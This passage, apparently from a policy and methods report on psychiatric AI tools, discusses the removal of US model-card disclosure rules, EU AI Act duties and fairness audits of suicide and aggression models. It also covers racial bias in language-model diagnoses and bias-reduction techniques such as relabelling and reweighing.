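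Bamboo says its scores support doctors' decisions and do not replace them. Its reports carry a notice that the information should not be the sole justification for providing or refusing medication. Although the notice helps the company argue that it does not intend doctors to rely primarily on the score, it does not help them decide how much to rely on it. A doctor who fears losing their licence may refuse a prescription despite the notice.

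### The rise and removal of federal model cards

Another American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), took a more direct route to disclosure. Its certification of electronic record software is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

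The HTI-1 rule made disclosure a condition of certification. It covered any tool that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that this definition did not depend on the tool's risk or purpose. A suicide-risk flag therefore came under the same rule as a forecast of missed appointments, whether or not the FDA considered the flag a device.

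From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each such tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. The resulting document became known as a *model card*. A neurology clinic could have learned from a suicide-risk tool's model card whether the developer had ever tested the model on neurology patients.

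Developers also had to publish information about how they managed each tool's risks. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), certified software had to let users record feedback on a tool and export it with the action taken, the user, the date and the place. A hospital could have used these exports to find out which flags its clinicians dismissed, information that a model card written before installation cannot include.

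The rule applied to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so a hospital that built its own model or bought one separately might receive no card. Scores that reach doctors through a state database, as NarxCare's do, could fall outside the rule for the same reason. The cards were for the software's users, and the rule gave patients no right to see one or to learn that a tool had scored them.

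In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement began, ONC proposed to abolish it. The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed this in a letter that sets out ONC's four reasons:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical knowledge to use the information.
- The expected savings and benefits had not appeared.
- Technology companies outside the certification programme did not have to meet the same standard.
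- Removing the burden would encourage innovation.

ONC wrote that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. But few researchers could have designed, carried out and published a study of model cards in the cards' first year, so the lack of published evidence is weak evidence that nobody used them.

The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14 and revised seven. Decision support is among the seven revised criteria. According to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, developers no longer have to display or update source attributes, or carry out the linked duty to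 manage the risks of predictive tools.

ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to give developers more time for what healthcare providers need and to bring more competitors into the market. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons for the model card changes: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Gayed's investment newsletter, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026), adds that ONC had not seen benefits that justified the cost and thought the requirement affected relatively few developers.

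The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. That total includes the rule's other changes, so it cannot show whether model cards cost more than they were worth.

A large majority of commenters on the model cards opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside. ONC acknowledged that transparency had value but went ahead with the removal. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, the date GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives for all but three of the rule's amending instructions. Until then, the old requirement remains in force.

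ONC accepted a very similar objection elsewhere in the same rule. It had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after healthcare providers warned that they would have to check for these protections themselves, and that small and rural practices could not make developers include them in contracts. Gayed defends the different treatment, arguing that buyers cannot easily verify security, whereas how a company explains its AI is a design choice that can be left to the market. But a small clinic cannot easily verify a model's training data either, and it has no more bargaining power to get a model card than to get encryption.

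### California's case for keeping the cards

The California Department of Justice based its objection partly on its own inquiry. In August 2022, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision-making software. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors built their models, and said vendors kept important information secret. Some had removed race from the data, but none of these reported checking whether this affected bias.

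This is stronger evidence that disclosure is needed than that the cards work. The inquiry began more than two years before developers had to supply the cards, and the letter gives no example of a hospital that used one to reject or correct a tool. Bonta also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. In about 90% of the more than 150 responses it collected, members rated transparency as important. Members of such a group are likely to favour transparency, and they may value it without reading model cards. The coalition's trial of its own model cards in 36 health systems is more persuasive, because those organisations did work that no regulator had required.

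Bonta responds to the complaint about busy clinicians by arguing that ONC should have improved the cards. That seems a reasonable answer to this complaint. A clinician with 15 minutes per patient will not read 31 items, but the developer could give the clinician three of them and the hospital's purchasing committee the rest. The letter also argues that removing the cards moves work from developers to healthcare providers. Federal anti-discrimination law still requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and without cards they will have to ask each vendor.

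ONC left safety to the FDA, but the FDA does not review decision-support software that meets the four conditions, one of which is that clinicians can examine the basis for the software's recommendations. Model cards were the main federal requirement that developers of such software put much of that basis in writing. The condition that clinicians can examine it still applies, but the FDA does not check in advance that an exempt product meets it.

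Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for an updated version whenever the model changes. A large health system may get developers to agree to these terms. Hospitals will also have to monitor performance themselves, because ONC no longer requires developers to do it.

Monitoring a tool after launch can show how often staff overrule it, which no disclosure made before launch could do. Nonalgorithmic describes records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not. WISeR concerns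 payment rather than diagnosis, but a mental health service could similarly record how often its staff overrule a flag.

### Psychiatric software under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a tool's developer to disclose information about it, whether or not the tool is part of health record software. The strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, and psychiatric software can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

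Most clinical tools will count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act because they are medical devices. Software is a medical device in the EU if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and it is class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Devices in all three classes need an assessment by an independent body, and the AI Act treats any AI device that needs this assessment as high-risk. A suicide-risk flag would probably meet this test easily, since a falsely low score could contribute to a death.

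The other route is the list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. It includes systems that triage emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. Software that ranks ordinary referrals to a therapy service may or may not be covered, depending on whether it decides who gets care or only how soon.

Hospitals that build their own tools are harder to classify. EU device law lets a health institution make devices for its own patients under lighter rules, without the independent assessment that would trigger high-risk status. The suicide-risk algorithm at the Dutch institution GGzE might therefore avoid the high-risk duties that would apply if a company sold it.

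Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover:

- the system's purpose and its level of accuracy, including how the developer measured it
- known circumstances in which it could endanger health or rights
- any features that help to explain its output
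- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people and information about the training, validation and test data
- what human oversight it needs, and how to maintain it

This requirement resembles the American model card, but developers cannot avoid it by staying out of a voluntary programme. They could dispute what the words "where appropriate" require, but would find it hard to justify omitting results by ethnic group from the instructions for a tool that predicts aggression. Article 10 separately regulates the quality of the data.

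Article 13 deals with hidden data better than with hidden models or hidden use. Code and weights stay private unless an authority needs them, and detailed technical documents go to assessors and regulators, who must protect trade secrets. The instructions go to the hospital, not the patient. A separate article requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but only if the system is listed in Annex III. That duty would not cover a patient whose hospital uses a suicide-risk flag that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, though data-protection law may still entitle the patient to information. Article 86, on the right to an explanation, is also limited to systems listed in Annex III.

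None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A tool already on the market by its deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply anyway. This gives companies some incentive to launch early and change little, which is awkward for models that need retraining as patients and recording habits change.

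In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where most of the high-risk duties, including Article 13, would no longer apply to them directly. Medical-device law already requires manufacturers to supply instructions and clinical evidence, and to publish a summary of safety and performance for class III devices. The public might therefore be able to read about a suicide-risk tool's accuracy only if the tool is in class III rather than class IIb.

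### The British regulatory sandbox

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device law still follows older European directives, which place much decision-support software in the lowest risk class. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that products in this class comply.

On 23 November 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and NICE launched a *sandbox* for mental health, a programme in which regulators and developers work together on the problems of evaluating new products. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) describes it as an extension of the agency's AI Airlock. The sandbox is part of the second phase of a programme that the Wellcome charity has funded since 2023. Clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness will also take part, and developers can now apply.

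The MHRA wants to find out what evidence and safeguards these products need. NICE will use the project to test ways of evaluating them, separately from its decisions about which technologies to recommend. The launch created no new disclosure duties. The examples in the announcement are mostly products that patients use themselves, such as therapeutic AI and virtual reality. The project may also help with suicide-risk flags or referral tools, but that depends partly on whether their developers apply and are willing to show regulators unpublished data.

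## Measuring whether errors fall unequally on patient groups

A tool's overall sensitivity mostly reflects how it performs in the largest patient group, so a tool can look accurate and still miss nearly everyone at risk in a smaller group. A fairness audit calculates sensitivity separately for each group and compares the results.

### How an audit works

The auditor first chooses which patient groups to compare, usually by race, sex and age. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an audit procedure and tries it on synthetic patients, adds 12 social factors because an audit limited to race and sex can miss gaps linked to insurance, income or housing. A psychiatric ward has good reason to add the route of admission, because nurses in Toronto gave apparently false high ratings to patients who arrived with the police.

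Auditors should also look at combinations of characteristics, because a problem that affects Black men may not show up in the average for all Black patients. Each added characteristic leaves fewer patients in each group. Four racial groups, two sexes and three age bands make 24 groups. Auditors should put patients with no recorded race in a separate group so that the audit includes them.

The auditor then decides which error matters most. In *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning for Predicting Recovery and Dropout in NHS Talking Therapies*, Shipman and Ushakova (2026) tried to predict which patients would drop out of therapy early, and compared true positive rates by age and ethnicity. That comparison makes sense if therapists use the prediction to offer extra support, because patients the model misses would not be offered it.

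Each figure needs a confidence interval, which in small groups can be so wide that the figure is nearly useless. If a tool catches 6 of the 12 suicide attempts in a group, its sensitivity there is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 79%. Even large datasets can contain very few cases from a group. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) covers 755,322 visits to a health system in Massachusetts, but its primary care test data contained one Black patient who attempted suicide, and its test data from mental health clinics contained twelve. With one case, sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%. In some of the tests, sensitivity was zero for Black patients, which the researchers call unfair treatment while acknowledging the small numbers.

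Merging small patient groups makes estimates of error rates more precise but can hide differences between those groups. Josselyn and colleagues combined Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander patients with those of unknown race. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) compared white with non-white patients in an audit of a model that identifies depression from health records. It found no significant difference in error rates, but this comparison might not reveal a failure that affects only one of the groups classed as non-white.

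A better solution is to test the model in a population where most patients belong to the small group. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* tested two models this way, using 331,588 visits by 13,761 patients, 94% of them American Indian or Alaska Native. Researchers had reported no such patients in the validation sample for one of the models, from Vanderbilt. In the other model's validation sample, they accounted for 1.1% of visits.

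Someone has to decide how large a gap between groups is tolerable. Many researchers borrow the *four-fifths rule*, which began as a screening test in US employment discrimination law, according to *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*. Under this rule, a gap is a concern if the ratio of the two groups' rates is outside about 0.80 to 1.25. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, for instance, applied that range to software that reads discharge summaries at an Australian hospital. But a threshold from hiring does not reflect how much harm a medical error does. A hospital would learn more by working out how many extra patients a gap affects and what happens to them.

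### Five definitions of fairness

A tool that either flags a patient or does not produces four counts in each group. True positives (TP) are flagged patients who have the outcome, and false positives (FP) are flagged patients who do not. False negatives (FN) are patients who have the outcome without a flag, and true negatives (TN) have neither. The common definitions of fairness each require a different quantity to match across groups:

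| Definition | What must be equal in every group |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of patients flagged: (TP + FP) ÷ (TP + FP + FN + TN) |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate (TPR): TP ÷ (TP + FN) |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate, and also false positive rate (FPR): FP ÷ (FP + TN) |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV): TP ÷ (TP + FP) |
| Calibration within groups | Share of patients with score *s* who have the outcome, which must equal *s* for every score |

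Researchers do not always use the names of fairness metrics in the same way. Josselyn and colleagues report an "equalized odds ratio" that compares only true positive rates, which makes it a measure of equal opportunity. A tool could do well on this measure while raising far more false alarms in one group, so anyone reading an audit should check the formula behind each metric.

Demographic parity is the only one of the five that ignores who has the outcome. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* prefers measures based on error rates or calibration for this reason. Hospital admission rates differed markedly between the groups it studied, so forcing the predicted rates to match would have moved them away from the actual rates. This argument assumes that the recorded outcomes are right, so it is more persuasive for hospital admissions, which leave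 little room for doubt, than for aggressive incidents, where the record depends on what staff choose to log.

*Equal opportunity* compares true positive rates across patient groups. This rate matters to a patient who will attempt suicide, because it is the chance that the tool will flag them. *Predictive parity* compares positive predictive values, which a clinician needs when interpreting a flag. *Preparing for the bedside*, which describes a model for postpartum depression, reports both kinds of measure for white and non-white women, along with demographic parity.

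### Why the definitions conflict

If the outcome is more common in one group than another, an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy all five definitions. Call a group's base rate p. The tool correctly flags a share p × TPR of the group and wrongly flags a share (1 − p) × FPR. The positive predictive value is therefore:

PPV = p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Rearranging this gives:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

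If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only the first bracket can differ. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate. Suppose a ward tool has a PPV of 40% and a TPR of 50% in two groups of 10,000 patients, with base rates of 5% and 10%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 500 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 250 | 500 |
| False flags | 375 | 750 |
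| Patients without the outcome | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| False positive rate | 3.9% | 8.3% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool catches half of the outcomes in each. Yet a patient who will never become violent is about twice as likely to be flagged in group B as in group A. The hospital could raise the threshold for group B until the group's false positive rate fell to 3.9%, but the tool would then catch fewer than half of group B's outcomes, and a flag would usually be more reliable in group B than in group A.

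Better software can reduce this conflict but not remove it. The false positive rates match if the base rates are equal or the tool never raises a false alarm, and no psychiatric tool comes close to the second condition. Calibration within groups creates a similar conflict. A calibrated model's average score equals the base rate, so scores average 10% in group B and 5% in group A. A single threshold will then usually flag more people in group B, whether or not they go on to have the outcome.

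These base rates come from records that may be biased. If staff log the same behaviour more readily in group B, the audit will count some of that group's false alarms as correct flags, and the group's actual false positive rate may be higher than 8.3%.

### The aggression model at CAMH

The most detailed psychiatric audit comes from the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health (CAMH), the Toronto hospital where Dharma and colleagues studied nurses' ratings. *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* (*npj Mental Health Research*, March 2026) used the records of 17,703 patients in acute care between January 2016 and May 2022. The researchers trained several types of model to predict aggressive incidents across 42,719 observation days. The best model, a random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees and had an AUC of 0.812.

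The preprint reports error rates by race, gender, route of admission, citizenship and housing. The positive predictive values (PPVs) below are approximate and derived from the researchers' F1 scores, which combine PPV and sensitivity in one number.

| Group | False positive rate | True positive rate | Approximate PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.0% | 31% | 16% |
| Black | 6.9% | 28% | 14% |
| Middle Eastern | 8.0% | 38% | 17% |
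| Women | 4.3% | 34% | 17% |
| Men | 5.4% | 32% | 17% |
| Admitted themselves | 3.3% | 32% | 20% |
| Brought in by police | 9.4% | 42% | 17% |
| Own their home | 3.3% | 29% | 18% |
| Supportive housing | 5.0% | 23% | 10% |
| Unstable or no housing | 8.3% | 46% | 15% |

For every 1,000 days when no incident followed, the model would raise about 69 false alarms for Black patients and 40 for white patients, a rate 1.7 times as high for Black patients. Its flags were correct about equally often for both groups. A company selling the model and a critic of it could therefore both be truthful if the company advertised something close to predictive parity and the critic cited the gap in false alarms.

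The four-fifths rule does not settle the dispute either, because the result depends on which rates the auditor compares. The ratio of false positive rates is 1.7, far outside the usual range. The specificities, which are 100% minus the false positive rates, are 93% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.97 is well within it.

Most of the gap in false positive rates between Black and white patients follows from the incident records. The formula implies that staff logged incidents on roughly 4% of Black patients' days and 2.5% of white patients' days. If the model had the same PPV and TPR for Black patients as for white patients, that difference alone would raise Black patients' false positive rate to about 6.5%, close to the 6.9% in the table. Whether the model is unfair therefore depends largely on whether the incident records are unfair.

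The route of admission raises the same problem. Staff logged an incident for about 8% of the patients brought in by police and under 2% of those who came by themselves. If those records are accurate, a model that ignored the route would lose information. But staff may also have kept a closer watch on the patients who came with the police.

Compared with home owners, patients in supportive housing had more false alarms, fewer correct warnings and a lower PPV. The model performs worse for them on every measure, so the definitions of fairness do not conflict here.

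When patients were grouped by both race and gender, Middle Eastern men had the highest false positive rate, at 9.3%. The rate for Middle Eastern women was 3.7%, lower than for white men (4.4%). An audit by race alone would have made the rate for these women look high.

The smallest groups show why the intervals matter. The model caught 100% of incidents among South Asian women, but the published rates imply there was only one. For Latin American patients, the preprint gives a true positive rate of 38.46% with a standard deviation of zero. That rate is apparently 5 of 13 incidents, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 68%. The standard deviations seem to describe how much results varied when the researchers retrained the model, not how much they would vary with different patients. Race was missing for 17% of patients, who have no row in the published breakdown.

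### Suicide models in different racial groups

In suicide prediction, the main danger is that the tool will miss patients at risk in a particular group. Yates Coley and colleagues (2021) tested two models, a logistic regression and a random forest, that predicted death by suicide within 90 days of an outpatient mental health visit. They used data from nearly 14 million visits by 1.4 million patients in seven American health systems, building the models on half of the patients and testing them on the rest.

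The 5% of visits that one of the models rated as highest risk included nearly half of the suicides among white patients but only about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, according to Kaiser Permanente. At a looser threshold of 10%, the logistic regression had a sensitivity of 62% for white patients and 10% for Black patients, while the random forest's sensitivity for Black patients was 7%.

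Differences in base rates could explain part of this gap. A recorded suicide followed 0.56 of every 10,000 visits by Black patients, compared with 2.65 for white patients, so a single threshold will tend to miss a larger share of suicides among Black patients. But the rate for American Indian and Alaska Native patients was 2.18, close to that of white patients, and the models still performed poorly for them. The logistic regression's AUC was only 0.60 for this group, little better than chance, compared with 0.83 for white patients.

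The results for small groups are imprecise. Only 65 visits by Black patients and 21 by American Indian and Alaska Native patients preceded a suicide, and these counts include the half of the data used for training. The 95% confidence interval for the 10% sensitivity runs from 0% to 23%. Even the top of that range is far below the figure for white patients, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

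Patients with no recorded race had the highest suicide rate, at 5.71 per 10,000 visits, and the logistic regression's sensitivity for them was 28%. An audit by race can easily leave these patients out, and would then miss a high-risk group whose suicides the model often failed to predict.

Kaiser Permanente's clinics use models that predict suicide attempts, not these two models. An audit of the model used in Washington state found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance, but Kaiser Permanente reported this result without figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large a gap the audit might have missed.

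The contrast may arise because attempts are much more common than deaths. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, which drew on similar American data, found that 0.65% of mental health visits were followed by an attempt within 90 days and 0.023% by a suicide. A model of attempts therefore has about 28 times as many cases to learn from, which should help most in small groups. But attempts are harder to count than deaths, which makes audits of attempt models less reliable.

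Later audits have also produced mixed results. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* describes a model for teenagers with an AUC of 0.79 for Black patients and 0.82 for white patients. The difference could be chance. The data included 200 Black teenagers who had attempted suicide, which makes this better evidence than most. But even equal AUCs would only mean that the model ranks patients equally well within each group, and its error rates at a given threshold could still differ.

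*Maltreatment-Exposure Screening and Adolescent Mental Health* shows that a measure can rank risk more accurately in one group but be better calibrated in another. The study tested whether a history of maltreatment could identify 12-year-olds with mental health problems. One measure of maltreatment ranked white children more accurately than Black children, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.67, but it underestimated white children's risk. The researchers found no such pattern for Black children. When they used maltreatment to predict later problems instead, the AUCs did not differ significantly by race.

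Josselyn and colleagues found worse performance for Hispanic patients in Massachusetts, especially in sensitivity. They also found that the suicide-attempt models released by Kaiser Permanente's research network transferred poorly. In primary care, the network's model had an AUC of 0.67 and a sensitivity of 25%, while a similar model trained on local records had an AUC of 0.76. If a model's overall accuracy can drop that much between health systems, its gaps between groups can change too, so an audit that finds no gaps in Washington state doesn't guarantee that a hospital elsewhere will have none.

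### Outreach and restraint

Auditors need to know what staff do with a flag before they can choose the right measure. *KAISEN* examines three clinical decisions to find which measure matters for each. The contrast between decisions is especially sharp in psychiatry.

Suppose a suicide-risk flag leads a nurse to phone the patient and offer an appointment. A false positive does little harm, but a false negative means someone at risk gets no call. The hospital should therefore look mainly at sensitivity, and a group with more false positives may even benefit from the extra attention. The failure Coley and colleagues found would be serious here, because Black and American Indian patients would receive little of the help.

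The CAMH model's 29 extra false alarms per 1,000 days would expose Black patients to 29 extra episodes of unnecessary force if staff responded to each aggression flag by restraining or secluding the patient, but to 29 extra conversations if staff talked with the patient instead.

If the hospital uses the flags to decide on restraint, it should compare false positive rates across groups. Restraining patients on the basis of a flag would be indefensible even if those rates were equal, since about five in six flags on Black, white or Middle Eastern patients had no matching incident (PPV 14% to 17%).

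The same flag can also lead to a phone call in one place and a frightening visit from police officers in another. NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*, in its summary of Coley and colleagues' study, notes that lowering the threshold for Black patients would identify more patients who later die by suicide, but could also expose people at low risk to unnecessary and intrusive interventions.

In paediatrics, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) tried to follow an audit through to patients' outcomes. Their paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, examines UTICalc, which estimates whether a feverish young child has a urinary tract infection. Doctors use the estimate to decide whether to insert a catheter for a urine sample. A 2022 revision removed race from the model and added two other predictors, which brought the true positive rates of Black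 and other children significantly closer together.

Anderson and colleagues then modelled the decisions and outcomes that would follow, including antibiotics and missed infections, and gave each outcome a value based on its cost. Under the revised model, 27 of 112 Black children gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. The estimated racial gap in the average value of outcomes fell by about half, from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not significant. The researchers conclude that fairer predictions did not produce fairer outcomes, which is a little too strong because the study may have been too small to confirm a reduction.

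Doing this calculation for a psychiatric tool requires putting a value on harms such as a night in seclusion or a missed suicide attempt. Patients and staff might disagree about those values, but a hospital that picks a fairness measure without discussing them has still made a judgement about which harms count.

### Language models and a patient's stated race

In a *counterfactual audit*, researchers change only the patient's ethnicity in a case. This can measure bias as well as expose unfaithful reasons from a language model. The researchers know that the clinical details are identical and, unlike in the studies above, do not depend on the accuracy of a hospital's record of what happened.

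Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3 that can run on a hospital's own computers. They wrote three versions of each of ten psychiatric cases, which omitted the patient's race, implied that the patient was African American, or stated it directly. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist scored the 120 responses for bias. Diagnoses changed little, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least.

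Because the design had no version with a white patient, it cannot show whether the models reacted to the patient being Black or to any mention of race. The study also had only one response for each combination of ten cases, four models and three versions (120 in total), too few to separate bias from random variation.

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, ran a much larger test and found large changes in diagnosis. They wrote 1,152 short cases, each opening with the patient's gender, race, age, income, English and place of residence. Half described clear anorexia, and half were ambiguous. They gave every case to ten models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.

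In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed major depression in 25% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46% of Asian patients and 25% of white patients. The models diagnosed depression about 2.5 times as often in Black patients as in white patients. McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as over six times more likely to receive that diagnosis, but their figure is an odds ratio.

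The difference appeared in all ten models, and was smallest in Llama 3.1 8B and largest in Mistral Large. Random variation probably didn't cause it, because the researchers used settings that make answers nearly repeatable, and a check of eight of the models found 97.5% agreement between two such settings.

The size of the effect is harder to trust. None of the 720 responses about white women gave a diagnosis of depression, which implies that about half of those about white men did. A difference that large needs to be replicated with new case descriptions. The models had to name a single diagnosis, which turns a slight preference into a complete change of answer. The models were also fairly old, and the researchers left out OpenAI's GPT-5 family although it was available.

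Ambiguous cases also have no agreed answer, so the audit can show that the models were inconsistent but not which patients they got wrong. One of the ambiguous patients had lost their appetite after a stressful event and denied any preoccupation with food or weight. Depression seems a reasonable diagnosis in that case, and the models may have diagnosed Black patients better than white ones. With a different patient, the same tendency to diagnose depression could delay treatment for a dangerous eating disorder.

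*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) presents MENTAT, a set of clinician-annotated questions about psychiatric decisions that can be used to test accuracy as well as consistency. Researchers can change the patient's gender, age or ethnicity in each question and see whether a model agrees with the clinicians less often for some groups.

Newer models do not always show racial bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patients of different races and sexes remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings differed by no more than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker because one of the two studies could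 not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

Young and Matthews studied pain treatment, but their method would transfer well to psychiatric diagnosis. They measured how often a model changes its answer when the case stays the same, which they call the noise floor. They cite earlier work in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of identical repeats. If changing the patient's race altered that agent's action in 8% of cases, that would not be evidence of bias. When a name was the only clue to race, Young and Matthews also used several names for each group, because a model might react to one particular name.

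With enough responses, an audit can also detect differences too small to matter. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 dental X-rays with different patient labels. All three models changed some recommendations depending on the labelled race or sex, and the effects were statistically robust. The largest effect was less than 6% of the distance between adjacent answer categories.

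Social details other than race can also change a model's advice. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study in which Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's social background. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. They also recommended it more often for Black patients and homeless patients. An unnecessary assessment may inconvenience the patient or put a psychiatric question on the record of someone who came in with chest pain.

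A patient's psychiatric history can be a source of bias. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage in which mentioning psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while mentioning race did not. An audit that varied only race would have missed this bias.

The wording of clinical notes can have a similar effect. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) gave nine language models medical notes in neutral and stigmatising versions, and all nine recommended less intensive care for the stigmatising versions. If staff use such language more often about Black patients, a model could give those patients worse advice even if race itself did not affect its output. Replacing "Black" with "white" in the notes would not reveal this, because the stigmatising language would stay in both versions. To detect it, a hospital would also have to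 rewrite the notes in neutral language and compare the results.

Results for one model are also a poor guide to another. Young and Matthews found that the white male patient used for comparison received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. They therefore recommend auditing the exact configuration a hospital intends to use.

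## Reducing bias, and the legal duties to do so

An audit can show that a tool misses more suicides among Black patients, or raises more false alarms about people who arrive with the police. To narrow such a gap, developers can change what the model predicts, which records count most in training, the training method, or the threshold for a flag. Hospitals can also change what staff do when a flag appears. Each option has a drawback, and most depend on the recorded outcomes being correct.

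### Choosing a different label

The best-known example comes from general medicine, where American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra support. It ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that predicting the number of active chronic conditions instead of total cost raised Black patients' share of the highest-risk group from 14% to 27%.

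A psychiatric ward could similarly train a model on injuries that needed treatment instead of on every logged incident. Staff have much less discretion over whether to record a broken nose than a raised voice. But injuries are rarer than threats, so the model would have fewer cases to learn from, and it would no longer predict threats, which staff also want to prevent. Changing the label also wouldn't remove any bias in the inputs, such as bias in which patients arrive with the police.

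Some labels contain a judgement that is easy to miss. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which patients would leave outpatient treatment for opioid addiction early. Their label counts patients who stop coming, but not those whom the clinic expels for breaking rules, who go to jail or who die, because outreach is less likely to prevent those outcomes. That makes sense for a tool that triggers outreach, but if clinics expel one group more readily, the model will underestimate how often people in that group lose their treatment.

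### Reweighing the data

*Reweighing* leaves every record unchanged but makes some records count more than others in training. A patient in group *a* with outcome *y* gets this weight:

weight = (share of patients in group *a* × share of patients with outcome *y*) ÷ share of patients with both

In the opioid data, 60% of Black patients' treatment episodes ended early, compared with 53% of white patients'. The formula gives these weights:

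| | Left early | Did not leave early |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| White patients | 1.02 | 0.98 |

With these weights, both groups appear to leave early at the overall rate of 54%, so race alone no longer helps predict who will leave.

Reweighing takes little computation and works with many kinds of model, and the finished tool does not need a patient's race as an input. But if Black patients really do leave treatment more often, perhaps because they live further from a clinic, the model will tend to underestimate their risk.

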